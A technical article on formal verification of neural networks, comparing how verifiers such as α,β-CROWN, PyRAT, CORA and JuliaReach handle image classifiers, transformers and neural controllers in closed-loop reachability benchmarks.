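Both of its ReLUs are unstable, because z can be above or below 2. If a verifier bounds each of them with two parallel lines of slope ½, it can conclude only that the result lies between z − ½ and z + ½. The original neuron needed no approximation. Repeating this for thousands of neurons would add a lot of slack without changing any output.

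α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 ReluSplitter instances, while PyRAT settled 94 and NNV 57. PyRAT had settled every ACAS Xu instance, and ACAS Xu is one of the four older benchmarks from which ReluSplitter took its starting networks. The published totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the extra unstable neurons. They do suggest that the weaker tools struggle with them.

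SuperSimple, a bare-bones entrant, shows roughly how often splitting is necessary. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN with fixed and with optimized slopes, and stops if those bounds are too loose. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a malware classification benchmark, with networks of up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 varying inputs, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters, it proved only 54 of 139. The ACAS Xu specifications cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so one set of straight lines is often too crude.

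Splitting works very well on ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs to divide. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 instances on the competition's list in under three seconds.

The competition also includes networks modeled on the NP-completeness proof. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half solvable and half not, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each. Four tools settled all 100 puzzles. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so these tools must be able to rule out most of them without checking each one. This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because random puzzles of this size are easy for modern 3-SAT solvers. NNV found solutions to all 50 solvable puzzles but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsolvable.

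### The type of nonlinearity

A single split divides a ReLU into two exactly linear halves, so the approximation error disappears. Transformers contain several functions that lack this property.

A transformer uses attention to relate the parts of its input to each other. Attention multiplies numbers computed from one part of the input by numbers computed from another, then turns the results into weights using exponentials and division. If two of the numbers being multiplied, p and q, each vary over a range of width d, any linear lower bound on their product must be off by at least d²/4 when both are at the middle of their ranges. Halving both ranges reduces this error to a quarter of its size, but no finite number of splits removes it.

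The vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks are fairly comparable. Both take 3,072 inputs, allow changes of 1/255 and have a limit of 100 seconds, and for both, the proposers removed properties that simple bounds could prove. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 167 properties for which it had found no counterexample, or 76%. On the transformers it proved 61.5%, although they are at least 30 times smaller. The proposers had also already simplified the transformers, using only two or three layers and an easier form of normalization. Part of the gap may exist because the transformers were trained with much less emphasis on making proofs easy.

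Tools can sometimes handle more complicated functions. In a benchmark on power grids, a second component checks the network's predictions against physical constraints by computing sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 instances, including 62 proofs. PyRAT settled 40 and NNV 19, so success here depended heavily on how well each tool approximates these functions.

The traffic-sign networks have the nonlinearity that is hardest to handle. They are binarized, so their weights or neuron outputs can only be +1 or −1, which lets them run on cheap hardware. Their neurons use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. If a ReLU's input ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, the upper line is at most 0.005 too high. For the sign function, any upper line is about 2 too high just below zero, however narrow the range. The sign function is also flat everywhere except at zero,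 so gradient-based methods have no direction to follow.

No tool proved any of the 45 properties of these networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine could be true, and the lack of proofs is weaker evidence of the verifiers' limits than it might seem. The three networks classify between 82% and 96% of German traffic signs correctly, but small changes to an image easily cause them to misclassify it. Vibecheck found 22 of the counterexamples and PyRAT only one, so even disproving properties is hard for most tools when the network is binarized.

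### How the network was trained

Two networks with the same layers and the same number of neurons can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The α,β-CROWN team found this when it prepared the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, according to its account in Müller and colleagues. Training only for provable bounds produced inaccurate networks that could be verified with plain intervals, which made them useless for a competition. Training only against attacks produced networks that the team considered unverifiable. The team settled on a mixture of the two, with 95% to 99% of the weight on provable bounds.

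Another 2022 benchmark used two networks with the same architecture that differed only in the strength of the attacks used in training. α,β-CROWN proved 20 of 72 properties for the network trained against weaker attacks and 28 of 72 for the network trained against stronger ones. For each image, the benchmark allowed changes of up to 70% of the smallest change known to fool the network. The allowed changes were therefore probably larger for the second network, yet α,β-CROWN proved more of its properties.

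Training also limits how many images any verifier could prove robust. In the 2022 figures, the medium-sized CIFAR-100 network misclassifies about 45 of every 100 test images and an attack succeeds on another 14, so no verifier could prove robustness for more than about 40. CROWN alone proves it for 29, which leaves 11 undecided. The competition draws mainly on those 11 and adds some images with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

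If α,β-CROWN proves 76% of the undecided group, as it did in 2026, it can prove robustness for about 38 of the 100 images, while a perfect verifier could reach at most 40. For TinyImageNet, the same calculation with Vibecheck's results gives about 21 out of a possible 22. These estimates assume that the networks haven't changed since 2022. Better verifiers could therefore add only a few more proofs for these networks, even though the solve rates are 80% and 89%. Most of the other images lack a proof because the network misclassifies them or can be made to by a small perturbation. The TinyImageNet network classifies only 35% of its test images correctly.

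That conclusion applies only to networks trained with verification in mind. For ordinary classifiers, the undecided group would probably be much larger. Even for certifiably trained classifiers, the best tool settled only 63% of the instances in a 2026 benchmark chosen to include difficult ones.

### One image or all inputs

Most of the image results above concern local robustness. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the usual research goal for this property as proving it for larger ε on larger networks. A proof of local robustness for a photograph of a cat covers only that photograph and images within ε of it, so a second photograph of the same cat would need its own proof.

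With 3,072 color values and ε = 1/255, the neighborhood contains roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ digital images, because each value can go up by one brightness level, go down by one, or stay the same. A single proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to test one by one. But to a person they all look the same as the original. If the cat turns its head or a cloud passes, many pixel values change by far more than one level, and the proof does not cover the new image.

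Each proof covers only the neighborhood of one test image. The share of test images with a proof can support an estimate of how often the network will be robust on new images, provided they resemble the test set, but the proofs do not guarantee robustness on those images.

Researchers can enlarge each neighborhood. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) presents MaRVeL, an optimizer that expands a specification in the directions where the network stays robust. Its specifications were 5.1 times as large as those of earlier methods. On a dataset with only two inputs, their average diameter reached 93% of the optimum, compared with 26% for earlier methods.

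A global property has to hold for every input in the network's operating range. The cersyve benchmark contains 12 instances that test such properties. Each network combines a controller, the equations of the system it controls, and a function meant to certify safety, and the property must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. These guarantees are much broader, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, making them about a thousand times smaller than the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

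ACAS Xu lies between the two. Its specifications cover whole ranges of encounters, but ten properties don't describe everything the system should do.

Limited computing power is one reason image benchmarks test only local properties. Another is that nobody knows how to write a set of inequalities on pixel values that includes every photograph of a stop sign and excludes everything else. Without such a description, even a much faster verifier would have no global property to prove. For an aircraft, by contrast, engineers can write down the relevant situations as ranges of distance, angle and speed.

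## Why is a network inside a control loop harder to verify?

The controller in the two-car benchmark has only 100 hidden neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and bounding its output for one set of inputs takes a fraction of a second. But to prove that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds, a verifier has to bound that output 50 times. Each new input set is computed by carrying the previous set, including any error in it, through the equations of motion. The task resembles verifying a network 50 times as deep, with differential equations between the layers.

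### One control step at a time

Most of the benchmarks use sample-and-hold control, in which the controller holds each action constant until it next reads the state, as in the two-car example.

Holding the controller's action constant between updates can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate u, and the controller sets u = −3x. If the controller updates u continuously, x moves smoothly to zero. If it updates u once per second and holds it constant in between, x becomes x − 3x = −2x after each second, so it overshoots zero and doubles in size every time.

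Closed-loop tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can get to. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the procedure in CORA, and most other tools follow the same outline:

1. Bound the network's output over all states in the current set.
2. Carry the states and the control actions together through the plant's differential equations for one control step, treating the action as an extra variable that doesn't change.
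3. Use the set at the end of the step as the starting set for the next one.

The verifier also keeps the sets that cover the times between readings, because a collision can happen partway through a control step. A safety property holds if none of these sets touches the dangerous region. A property about reaching a goal holds if the whole set for the required time lies inside the goal region.

The tools fix a time horizon in advance because the problem is unsolvable in general without one. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this with a ReLU network that has six hidden layers and three inputs: a line number in a simple computer program and the values of two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the plant only feeds the output back as the next state. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches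 a certain state then means deciding whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

The proof must cover an unlimited number of loop steps. If the number were fixed, this loop would unroll into one deeper ReLU network, which a complete verifier could handle in principle. Realistic plants add another difficulty because tools cannot, in general, compute the exact reachable set for nonlinear differential equations, even over a short horizon. They have to over-approximate it, and the errors can build up from step to step.

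### How a bound grows while the true set shrinks

A system with one variable can illustrate the build-up. Suppose the next state is x + u, where x is the current state and the controller sets u = −0.5x. The next state is then 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

Now suppose the verifier passes only intervals between the network analysis and the plant analysis. The network analysis correctly bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5. The plant analysis adds this interval to the one for x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0.5, which can't happen together because the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1.

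The interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true set halves. After ten steps, the interval is about 58 times as wide as the starting set, and the true set is about a thousandth as wide as it started. The interval is still a sound bound, but it can't be used to prove that the system settles down.

A good controller makes this problem worse. When the state drifts, the controller pushes it back, so the system's safety depends on the action responding to the state. An analysis that ignores this dependence includes cases in which the controller pushes the state the wrong way.

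Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *POLAR-Express*. They connected α,β-CROWN to Flow*, an established tool for differential equations, and passed only intervals of control values between the two. On 30 test problems, most with controllers of two or three 20-neuron layers, this combination proved no properties and disproved two. Their own tool, POLAR-Express, which tracks the link between state and action, proved 26 and disproved the other four.

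POLAR-Express's developers chose the settings for the rival tools, which may have favored their own, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 to zero. The interval method was also slow, because an inflated set makes the next step's calculation harder. On a two-car problem, it ran for half an hour without a result, while POLAR-Express needed less than three seconds.

The number of control steps therefore matters more than the number of seconds. In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds and updates its action every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is one reason most tools cannot handle the benchmark.

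### The wrapping effect

Even if the verifier keeps the link between x and u within each step, its bounds can grow too loose if it converts the result to a box before the next step. Consider a system with two variables that rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. After one step, a square of starting states is the same size but stands on its corner. The smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates that box, so the verifier needs an even larger one to enclose it.

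After eight steps the true square is back where it started, while the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and some use the name for any error that accumulates in this way. Such rotation is common in physical systems. For example, a swinging pendulum keeps exchanging height for speed, so its state moves around a loop when plotted as angle against speed.

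*POLAR-Express* describes a way to avoid this error when the steps are linear. The verifier stores the original square and the combined rotation, and computes a box only when it needs one. Eight turns of 45 degrees combine into a full turn, so the error disappears. Zonotopes also avoid the error, because rotating a zonotope's directions gives another zonotope with no approximation.

Another option is to analyze several control steps in a single calculation. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this "symbolic" analysis, as opposed to "concrete" analysis, which computes a new set after each step. In the earlier example, symbolic analysis of two steps gives x + u = 0.5x and then 0.25x, without computing an interval in between. But the calculation has to include a copy of the network for every step.

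*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, takes an intermediate approach for plants that move in discrete steps. It computes bounds for the network and the plant together, as one large function, which preserves the link between them within a step. The wrapping effect remains if the result of each step is enclosed in a box before the next.

Exact methods avoid both kinds of error, but the sets they compute become very complicated. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of one exact representation grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons over all time steps. The two-car controller could have up to 100 unstable neurons at each of 50 steps, or 5,000 in all.

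### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. The state and action are both written in terms of the starting state, which preserves the relationship between them. In the example, the state is x₀ and the action is −0.5x₀, so the next state is their sum, 0.5x₀. After ten steps, the model gives the exact state, x₀/1024.

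To carry a Taylor model through a differential equation, the verifier computes a polynomial and then checks a guess for the remainder. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, set out the procedure. As an example, take dx/dt = −x over 0.1 seconds, with x₀ between −1 and 1. Substituting an approximate solution into the equation and integrating, twice over, gives the polynomial

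x₀(1 − t + t²/2)

Suppose the verifier tries a remainder of ±0.0002. It substitutes the polynomial plus this remainder into the equation again and integrates. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.00019. This is less than 0.0002, which proves that the true solution stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. If the difference had been larger than 0.0002, the verifier would have tried a wider remainder.

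The remainders can still grow, because the verifier usually handles them as plain intervals. If it can establish only that u is within 0.05 of −0.5x, the first step gives 0.5x₀ ± 0.05. In the second step, the controller's response partly cancels this error, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation, so it multiplies the remainder by 1.5 and adds another 0.05. After ten steps the remainder is about ±5.7. Intervals alone would give ±63, while tracking each error with its own variable would keep the total error below ±0.1.

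POLAR-Express tracks remainders this way from layer to layer inside the network, so its running time grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly.

The polynomials can also become very long. A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have as many terms as there are ways to choose k items from n + k. A degree 3 polynomial can have 35 terms with four variables and 455 with twelve. At degree 5, twelve variables give up to 6,188 terms, and the verifier needs a separate polynomial for each state variable. Shen and Chou limit this growth by keeping only the linear terms and, optionally, a restricted kind of quadratic term. Storage then grows with the square of the number of state variables, and the calculations suit a GPU, but the remainder has to cover everything the shorter polynomial leaves out.

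### Polynomial zonotopes

Ordinary zonotopes can represent rotation and stretching exactly, but not bending. If a vehicle drives ten meters in some direction within 30 degrees of straight ahead, its possible end points form an arc. Any zonotope that contains the arc also contains points inside the curve that the vehicle can't reach.

A polynomial zonotope can be curved because it can include powers and products of its variables. For example, the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form a piece of a parabola. Some variables may appear in several terms, so those terms change together. Others appear only once and represent independent errors.

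CORA uses this representation for both the network and the plant. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each unstable ReLU with a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. For a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 2, the curve is

g(z) = (z + 2)²/8

The curve is at most 0.5 above the ReLU, so the output falls in a band of height 0.5, compared with a height of 1 for the parallel lines of the standard zonotope method.

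The network's control action is then a polynomial in the same variables as the state. When CORA combines the two sets, it keeps these shared variables, so in the running example it would add α and −0.5α to get 0.5α. Errors also have their own variables, and Kochdumper and colleagues credit these with preventing the rapid growth of remainders seen in Taylor models.

The representation grows quickly because squaring a sum creates a new term for every pair of old ones. Ten terms can become 65 after one layer and 2,210 after two. CORA merges terms where it can and replaces the set with a simpler, slightly larger one when there are too many terms. For the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic curves in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest.

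Their method was faster than the published results of other tools on all but two of the control problems they tried. On a two-car problem it took 2 seconds, while an earlier version of POLAR-Express took 312. The times for the other tools come from different papers and probably different computers, but a factor of about 150 is too large to attribute to hardware.

### How the four competition tools combine network and plant

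The tools in the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP differ mainly in what they pass between the two analyses:

| Tool | Network analysis | Plant analysis | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes | State and action share variables |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds | Taylor models | Action enters as a linear function of the state, plus an error |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | Taylor models | Conversion at every control step |
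| immrax | Linear bounds | Intervals or polytopes | One combined system with continuous feedback |

Like the combination that failed in the *POLAR-Express* tests, CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation from the α,β-CROWN family for the network and Flow* for the plant. But it inserts CROWN's linear bounds into the Taylor models, whereas the older combination passed intervals.

In one test problem, a network with three layers of 64 neurons controlled the rotation of a rigid body. The older combination stopped without a result after almost ten minutes. In 2026, CROWN-Reach proved a property of a system with the same description in 3.2 seconds. Newer hardware and three years of other improvements explain some of the speedup, but the result is consistent with the view that the connection was the weak point.

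JuliaReach has to translate between two kinds of set. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, keep the linear part of each polynomial exactly and put an interval around the rest. One of their examples includes the polynomial

1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²

with both variables between −1 and 1. The last term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the zonotope replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3 and the expression becomes 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3. The translation loses the fact that the last term is large only when x₁ is near −1 or 1.

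After the network analysis, JuliaReach reuses its existing Taylor model of the state and adds new entries only for the control actions. This preserves the links between state variables such as position and speed. Schilling and colleagues designed the method to work with almost any pair of existing analyses, so it is easy to update when either improves. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that the method still loses some links in the conversion.

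immrax avoids the alternation between network and plant altogether. *immrax* (2024) presents it as a toolbox for interval analysis that can run in parallel. It builds a larger system of differential equations whose solution describes the bounds themselves, so a single simulation gives an over-approximation for the whole set. A newer method in the same tool replaces boxes with polytopes (shapes with flat faces) and uses a linear approximation of the motion around a central trajectory, which should reduce wrapping.

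However, immrax supports only continuous feedback. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved the specification for the sampled controller. immrax found a violation because, with continuous feedback, the pendulum does not reach the required range in time. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

### Splitting the starting set

If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the starting set and analyze each piece separately, just as it can split the input set of a single network. Splitting tightens the bounds because most sources of error shrink along with the set.

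The interval version of the running example shows how much splitting can help. If the verifier cuts the range from −1 to 1 into equal pieces, the center of each piece moves toward zero as it should, and only its width grows, by a factor of 1.5 per step. With 58 pieces, the combined bound after ten steps is no wider than the starting set. Keeping the bound within that width after 20 steps takes more than 3,300 pieces.

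Here too, the number of boxes to analyze grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, because splitting each of d dimensions into k pieces makes kᵈ boxes. Two independent variables that behave like the one in the example would need 58² = 3,364 analyses for ten steps, and six would need about 38 billion.

Teams reduce the number of boxes by splitting only the variables where it helps. The quadrotor benchmark, a simulated drone, has 12 state variables, but six of them start at zero. CROWN-Reach split the other six into 8, 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1 pieces, making 1,024 boxes, and took 58 minutes. Splitting each of those six into eight pieces would have made 262,144 boxes, and doing so for all 12 would have made 69 billion. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds, so a better representation of sets can save far more time than faster splitting.

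The number of pieces also depends on how precisely a tool handles the network. In one benchmark, a controller steadies a cart on a spring by rotating a weight. For the same ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach used 12 boxes and JuliaReach used 240. Schilling and colleagues found in 2021 that their zonotope method was imprecise for this controller and required a lot of splitting.

Much of the computation after splitting a starting set may be redundant. When Schilling and colleagues split the starting set of a simulated car into 24 boxes, the reachable sets soon overlapped because the controller steered them all towards the same path. Merging overlapping sets would save time but can bring back the error that splitting removed. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, early tools that computed exact sets for ReLU controllers produced a number of sets that grew so fast that the tools had to merge them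 into larger shapes, often with large over-approximations.

Splitting the starting set barely helps in some cases. Schilling and colleagues tested an older tool, Sherlock, on a double pendulum with four state variables. Its bounds diverged after seven control steps even when they cut each dimension into 30,000 pieces. Covering the whole set at that resolution would take 8 × 10¹⁷ analyses.

*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that methods that carry sets of states forward scale poorly with the number of state variables, and studies the alternative of simulating the system from many individual starting states. These simulations are easy to run in parallel, but they give an estimate of the reachable set instead of a deterministic guarantee.

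The boxes in a split are also independent, so a verifier can analyze them in parallel. But a thousand times as many processors allow only about ten more halvings in the same time, and cutting each dimension of a 12-dimensional starting set in half once takes twelve.

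## Which controller sizes, horizons and dimensions are tractable?

The 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP AINNCS split its 12 benchmarks into 23 instances. At least one of the four tools reached a definite result on the full starting set for 21 of them, with 14 proofs and seven counterexamples. The two unresolved instances, a docking spacecraft and a pole balanced on a cart, have only four state variables each, while two tools proved a property of a simulated drone with 12 state variables. Dimension alone therefore doesn't determine which systems are tractable.

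### The 2026 results

The table gives the results Sasaki and colleagues published. They don't state the size of every controller, so the sizes for the single pendulum, the airplane and the ReLU version of TORA come from Kochdumper and colleagues, who used these benchmarks in 2022. The "starting set" column shows how many state variables vary at the start and how wide their ranges are. V means verified, F falsified and U unknown, and the number after the letter is the time in seconds. V* means the tool proved the specification only for a smaller starting set, and a dash means there is no published result.

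| Benchmark | States | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Starting set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 4 vary, 0.2–20 | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.12 | V 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 4 vary, 0.1 | V 9.0 | V 2.9 | – | V 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 4 vary, 0.02–0.03 | V 4.7 | V 7.1 | V 0.04 | V 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 4 vary, 0.02–0.03 | V 2.4 | V 5.9 | V 0.04 | V 0.12 |
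| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 4 vary, 0.01–0.05 | V 8.0 | V 10.5 | – | V 7.1 |
| VerticalCAS (8 instances) | 3, plus advisory | 9 networks of 5 × 20 | 10 | 1 varies, 4 | 3 V, 5 F; under 0.3 each | 3 V, 5 F; under 0.4 each | – | 2 V, 2 F; under 0.03 each |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 | 2 vary, 0.175–0.2 | V 4.1 | V 0.65 | F 0.03 | V 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | not stated | 20 | 4 vary, 0.3 | U 5.6 | V 67 | – | V 825 |
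| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | not stated | 20 | 4 vary, 0.3 | F 5.6 | F 1.2 | – | F 0.39 |
| Airplane | 12 | 3 × 100 | 20 | 6 vary, 1 | F 6.8 | F 6.1 | – | F 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 6 vary, 0.01 | V 5.2 | V 3.2 | unclear, 0.92 | V 7.2 |
| Quadrotor (drone) | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 6 vary, 0.8 | V 33 | V 3,466 | – | V* 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | 4 vary, 0.56–36 | U 95 | – | – | V* 7.5 |
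| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 vary, 0.2 | V 412 | V 135 | – | U |
| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 vary, 0.2 | V 2.3 | V 22 | V 33 | V 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 500 | 4 vary, 0.1–0.2 | V* 227 | U 6.5 | – | – |

TORA is a cart on a spring that a controller steadies by rotating a weight. The unicycle is a simple model of a car, and attitude control involves rotating a rigid body. The immrax results apply to continuous feedback. Immrax's attitude control result is unclear because the competition report lists it as falsified in a table but describes it as verified in the text. All the tools ran on a server with a 64-core processor. JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several benchmarks, but the other tools' results barely changed from 2025.

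The VerticalCAS proofs cover less than the benchmark's specification requires. The system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and after most advisories the pilot can choose among three accelerations. The specification requires the aircraft to avoid a near collision for every choice. Ten steps with three options each give up to 59,049 sequences, but the tools checked only two fixed rules, one at a time. Under the first, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. Under the second, the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. The counterexamples disprove the full specification for three of the four starting climb rates. For the fourth, the tools proved safety only under these two rules, so other sequences remain unchecked.

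### How large the proved systems are

The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The docking controller, with 512 neurons, is the largest whose size is stated. Among systems proved for the full starting set, the unicycle's controller has the most neurons, with 500 in a single layer. The ReLU controller for TORA has fewer neurons but more parameters, about 20,800. The VGGNet-16 image classifier, which α,β-CROWN verified as a standalone network, has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the TORA controller.

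These figures describe the benchmarks the organizers chose, so they don't show where the tools would fail. The category has used the same 12 benchmarks since 2024, and nobody has entered a controller with, for example, a million parameters. CROWN-Reach's developers say its bound propagation can scale to very large networks, but no benchmark tests this. Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding larger networks in future editions.

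The longest proofs for a full starting set cover 50 control steps. CartPole requires 500, and the competition has no benchmark with a horizon in between. Measured in time, the longest such proof covers 20 seconds, for TORA with its ReLU controller.

The benchmarks have at most 12 state variables, and no more than six of them vary in any starting set. In the quadrotor and airplane benchmarks, the other six start at exactly zero. They don't stay at zero, so the tools still have to track all 12, but the competition provides no evidence about systems with initial uncertainty in more than six dimensions.

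### The quadrotor

The drone has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. A network with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons sets three control values every 0.1 seconds. At the start the drone is level and not rotating, and each position and velocity variable can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The specification requires the altitude to settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within a horizon of five seconds, or 50 control steps.

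A proof therefore has to show that the controller narrows the range of possible altitudes from 0.8 to at most 0.12, so a bound that stays 0.8 wide is not tight enough.

CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the specification, although CROWN-Reach, with its 1,024 pieces, took about 100 times as long. Agreement between two tools with different methods is useful because one tool's results can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with other tools in 2023, they found that the sets CORA computed for a 12-state quadrotor missed some of the simulated flights and so were not valid over-approximations.

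JuliaReach could not prove the specification for the full starting set, although simulations suggested that it was true. It succeeded when each of the six ranges was made 100 times narrower, from −0.004 to 0.004, which left 10⁻¹² of the original volume. Covering the full set with boxes of that size would take a trillion runs of about ten seconds each, or roughly 300,000 years on the competition server if they ran one after another. The JuliaReach team doesn't claim that this is the largest box that works, so the number of runs needed could be much lower.

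The smaller starting set also makes the task easier because its altitude range is only 0.008 wide, so the bound can grow up to fifteenfold and still fit inside the goal region. JuliaReach's proof shows that a drone starting almost exactly at the origin reaches the right altitude, but it provides little evidence that the controller corrects for differences in starting position, which is most of what the full specification tests.

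### The airplane

The airplane benchmark also has 12 states, and its controller is larger, with three layers of 100 neurons. Three tools each took under seven seconds to show that its specification is false, which is much easier than proving a true specification in the same number of dimensions.

As with a network on its own, one counterexample is enough to show that the system is unsafe. A tool can simulate from a single point, so the wrapping effect has almost nothing to enlarge. JuliaReach started with every varying state variable at its highest value, and the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control steps. Simulation has small numerical errors, so CORA and JuliaReach also computed an enclosure guaranteed to contain the trajectory. This enclosure stays thin over a few steps.

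This specification was also easy to violate. The three orientation angles must stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds, but each can start anywhere from 0 to 1. An angle can therefore start at its upper limit, where any increase violates the specification. Sideways position has the same limits, and sideways velocity can start as high as 1.

The double pendulum with the "more robust" controller is a similar case. All three tools that tried it found a violation, and two of them started from the point where all four variables equal 1.3. The "less robust" controller satisfied its specification, but that specification was looser. It required the variables to stay between −1.7 and 2, while the "more robust" controller had to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5.

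The quadrotor is the only 12-state system in the competition with a proof, so claims about what the tools can prove in 12 dimensions rest on that one example.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking benchmark, a small spacecraft approaches another one in two dimensions. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the equations of motion are linear. The controller sets the thrust once per second for 40 seconds. The specification is a speed limit that gets stricter as the spacecraft approaches:

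√(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 √(x² + y²)

This benchmark's specification combines squares and square roots, while every other specification in the competition limits variables separately or in simple linear combinations. Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark remains unsolved because of this specification, and they consider the plant and the controller relatively simple.

The tools' results suggest that the form of the specification is only part of the problem. CORA's developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time", which happens in the loop, before the tool compares the set with the speed limit. JuliaReach also failed on the full starting set, but it proved the specification in 7.5 seconds when its developers halved both velocity ranges. That cut the starting set to a quarter of its volume and left the network, the plant and the specification unchanged. So neither the nonlinear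 formula nor the 512 neurons is enough on its own to explain the failures.

The starting set also comes very close to violating the speed limit. Both positions start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. The highest possible starting speed is 0.28 × √2, or about 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting point, where both positions are 70, is about 0.403. The margin is less than 2%, so a verifier that overestimates the speed there by 2% cannot complete the proof, however well it handles the other 39 seconds. Halving the velocities lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 and makes the margin about 28 times as large.

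Earlier results support this reading. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, three tools each took less than a minute to prove that a docking controller with two layers of 64 neurons obeyed the same kind of speed limit over 120 steps. The spacecraft started much closer, with both positions between 24 and 26, and its velocities were known exactly and left a comfortable margin. From that smaller starting set, the tools could handle both the nonlinear specification and a horizon three times as long.

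Halving the velocities both shrinks the starting set and widens the margin, so we can't tell from JuliaReach's result which matters more. A variant that kept the full starting set and raised the speed limit slightly would separate the two effects, but the competition doesn't include one.

### CartPole

In CartPole, the cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero, and their velocities up to 0.05. Between eight and ten seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The verifier must therefore prove that the controller shrinks the position and angle ranges by a factor of 100 over 400 steps, then keeps them that small for another 100 steps.

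CORA proved this in 227 seconds for a starting set with each radius reduced to 40% of the original. In four dimensions, that leaves about 2.6% of the volume (0.4⁴). CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for the full set after 6.5 seconds, and the other two tools have no published result.

The reduced proof is still substantial because the position and angle have to shrink from 0.04 to 0.001, a factor of 40. To prove this, CORA must have captured the controller's stabilizing effect over hundreds of steps. JuliaReach's proof for the reduced quadrotor set didn't require such shrinking.

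Cutting each of the four ranges into three would give 81 boxes, each slightly smaller than the one CORA handled. At 227 seconds per box, covering the full set would take about five hours. But CORA's box is in the middle of the set, close to the balanced position, where the pole's motion is nearly linear. The outer boxes are farther from that position, and the published results don't show whether CORA could prove the specification for them.

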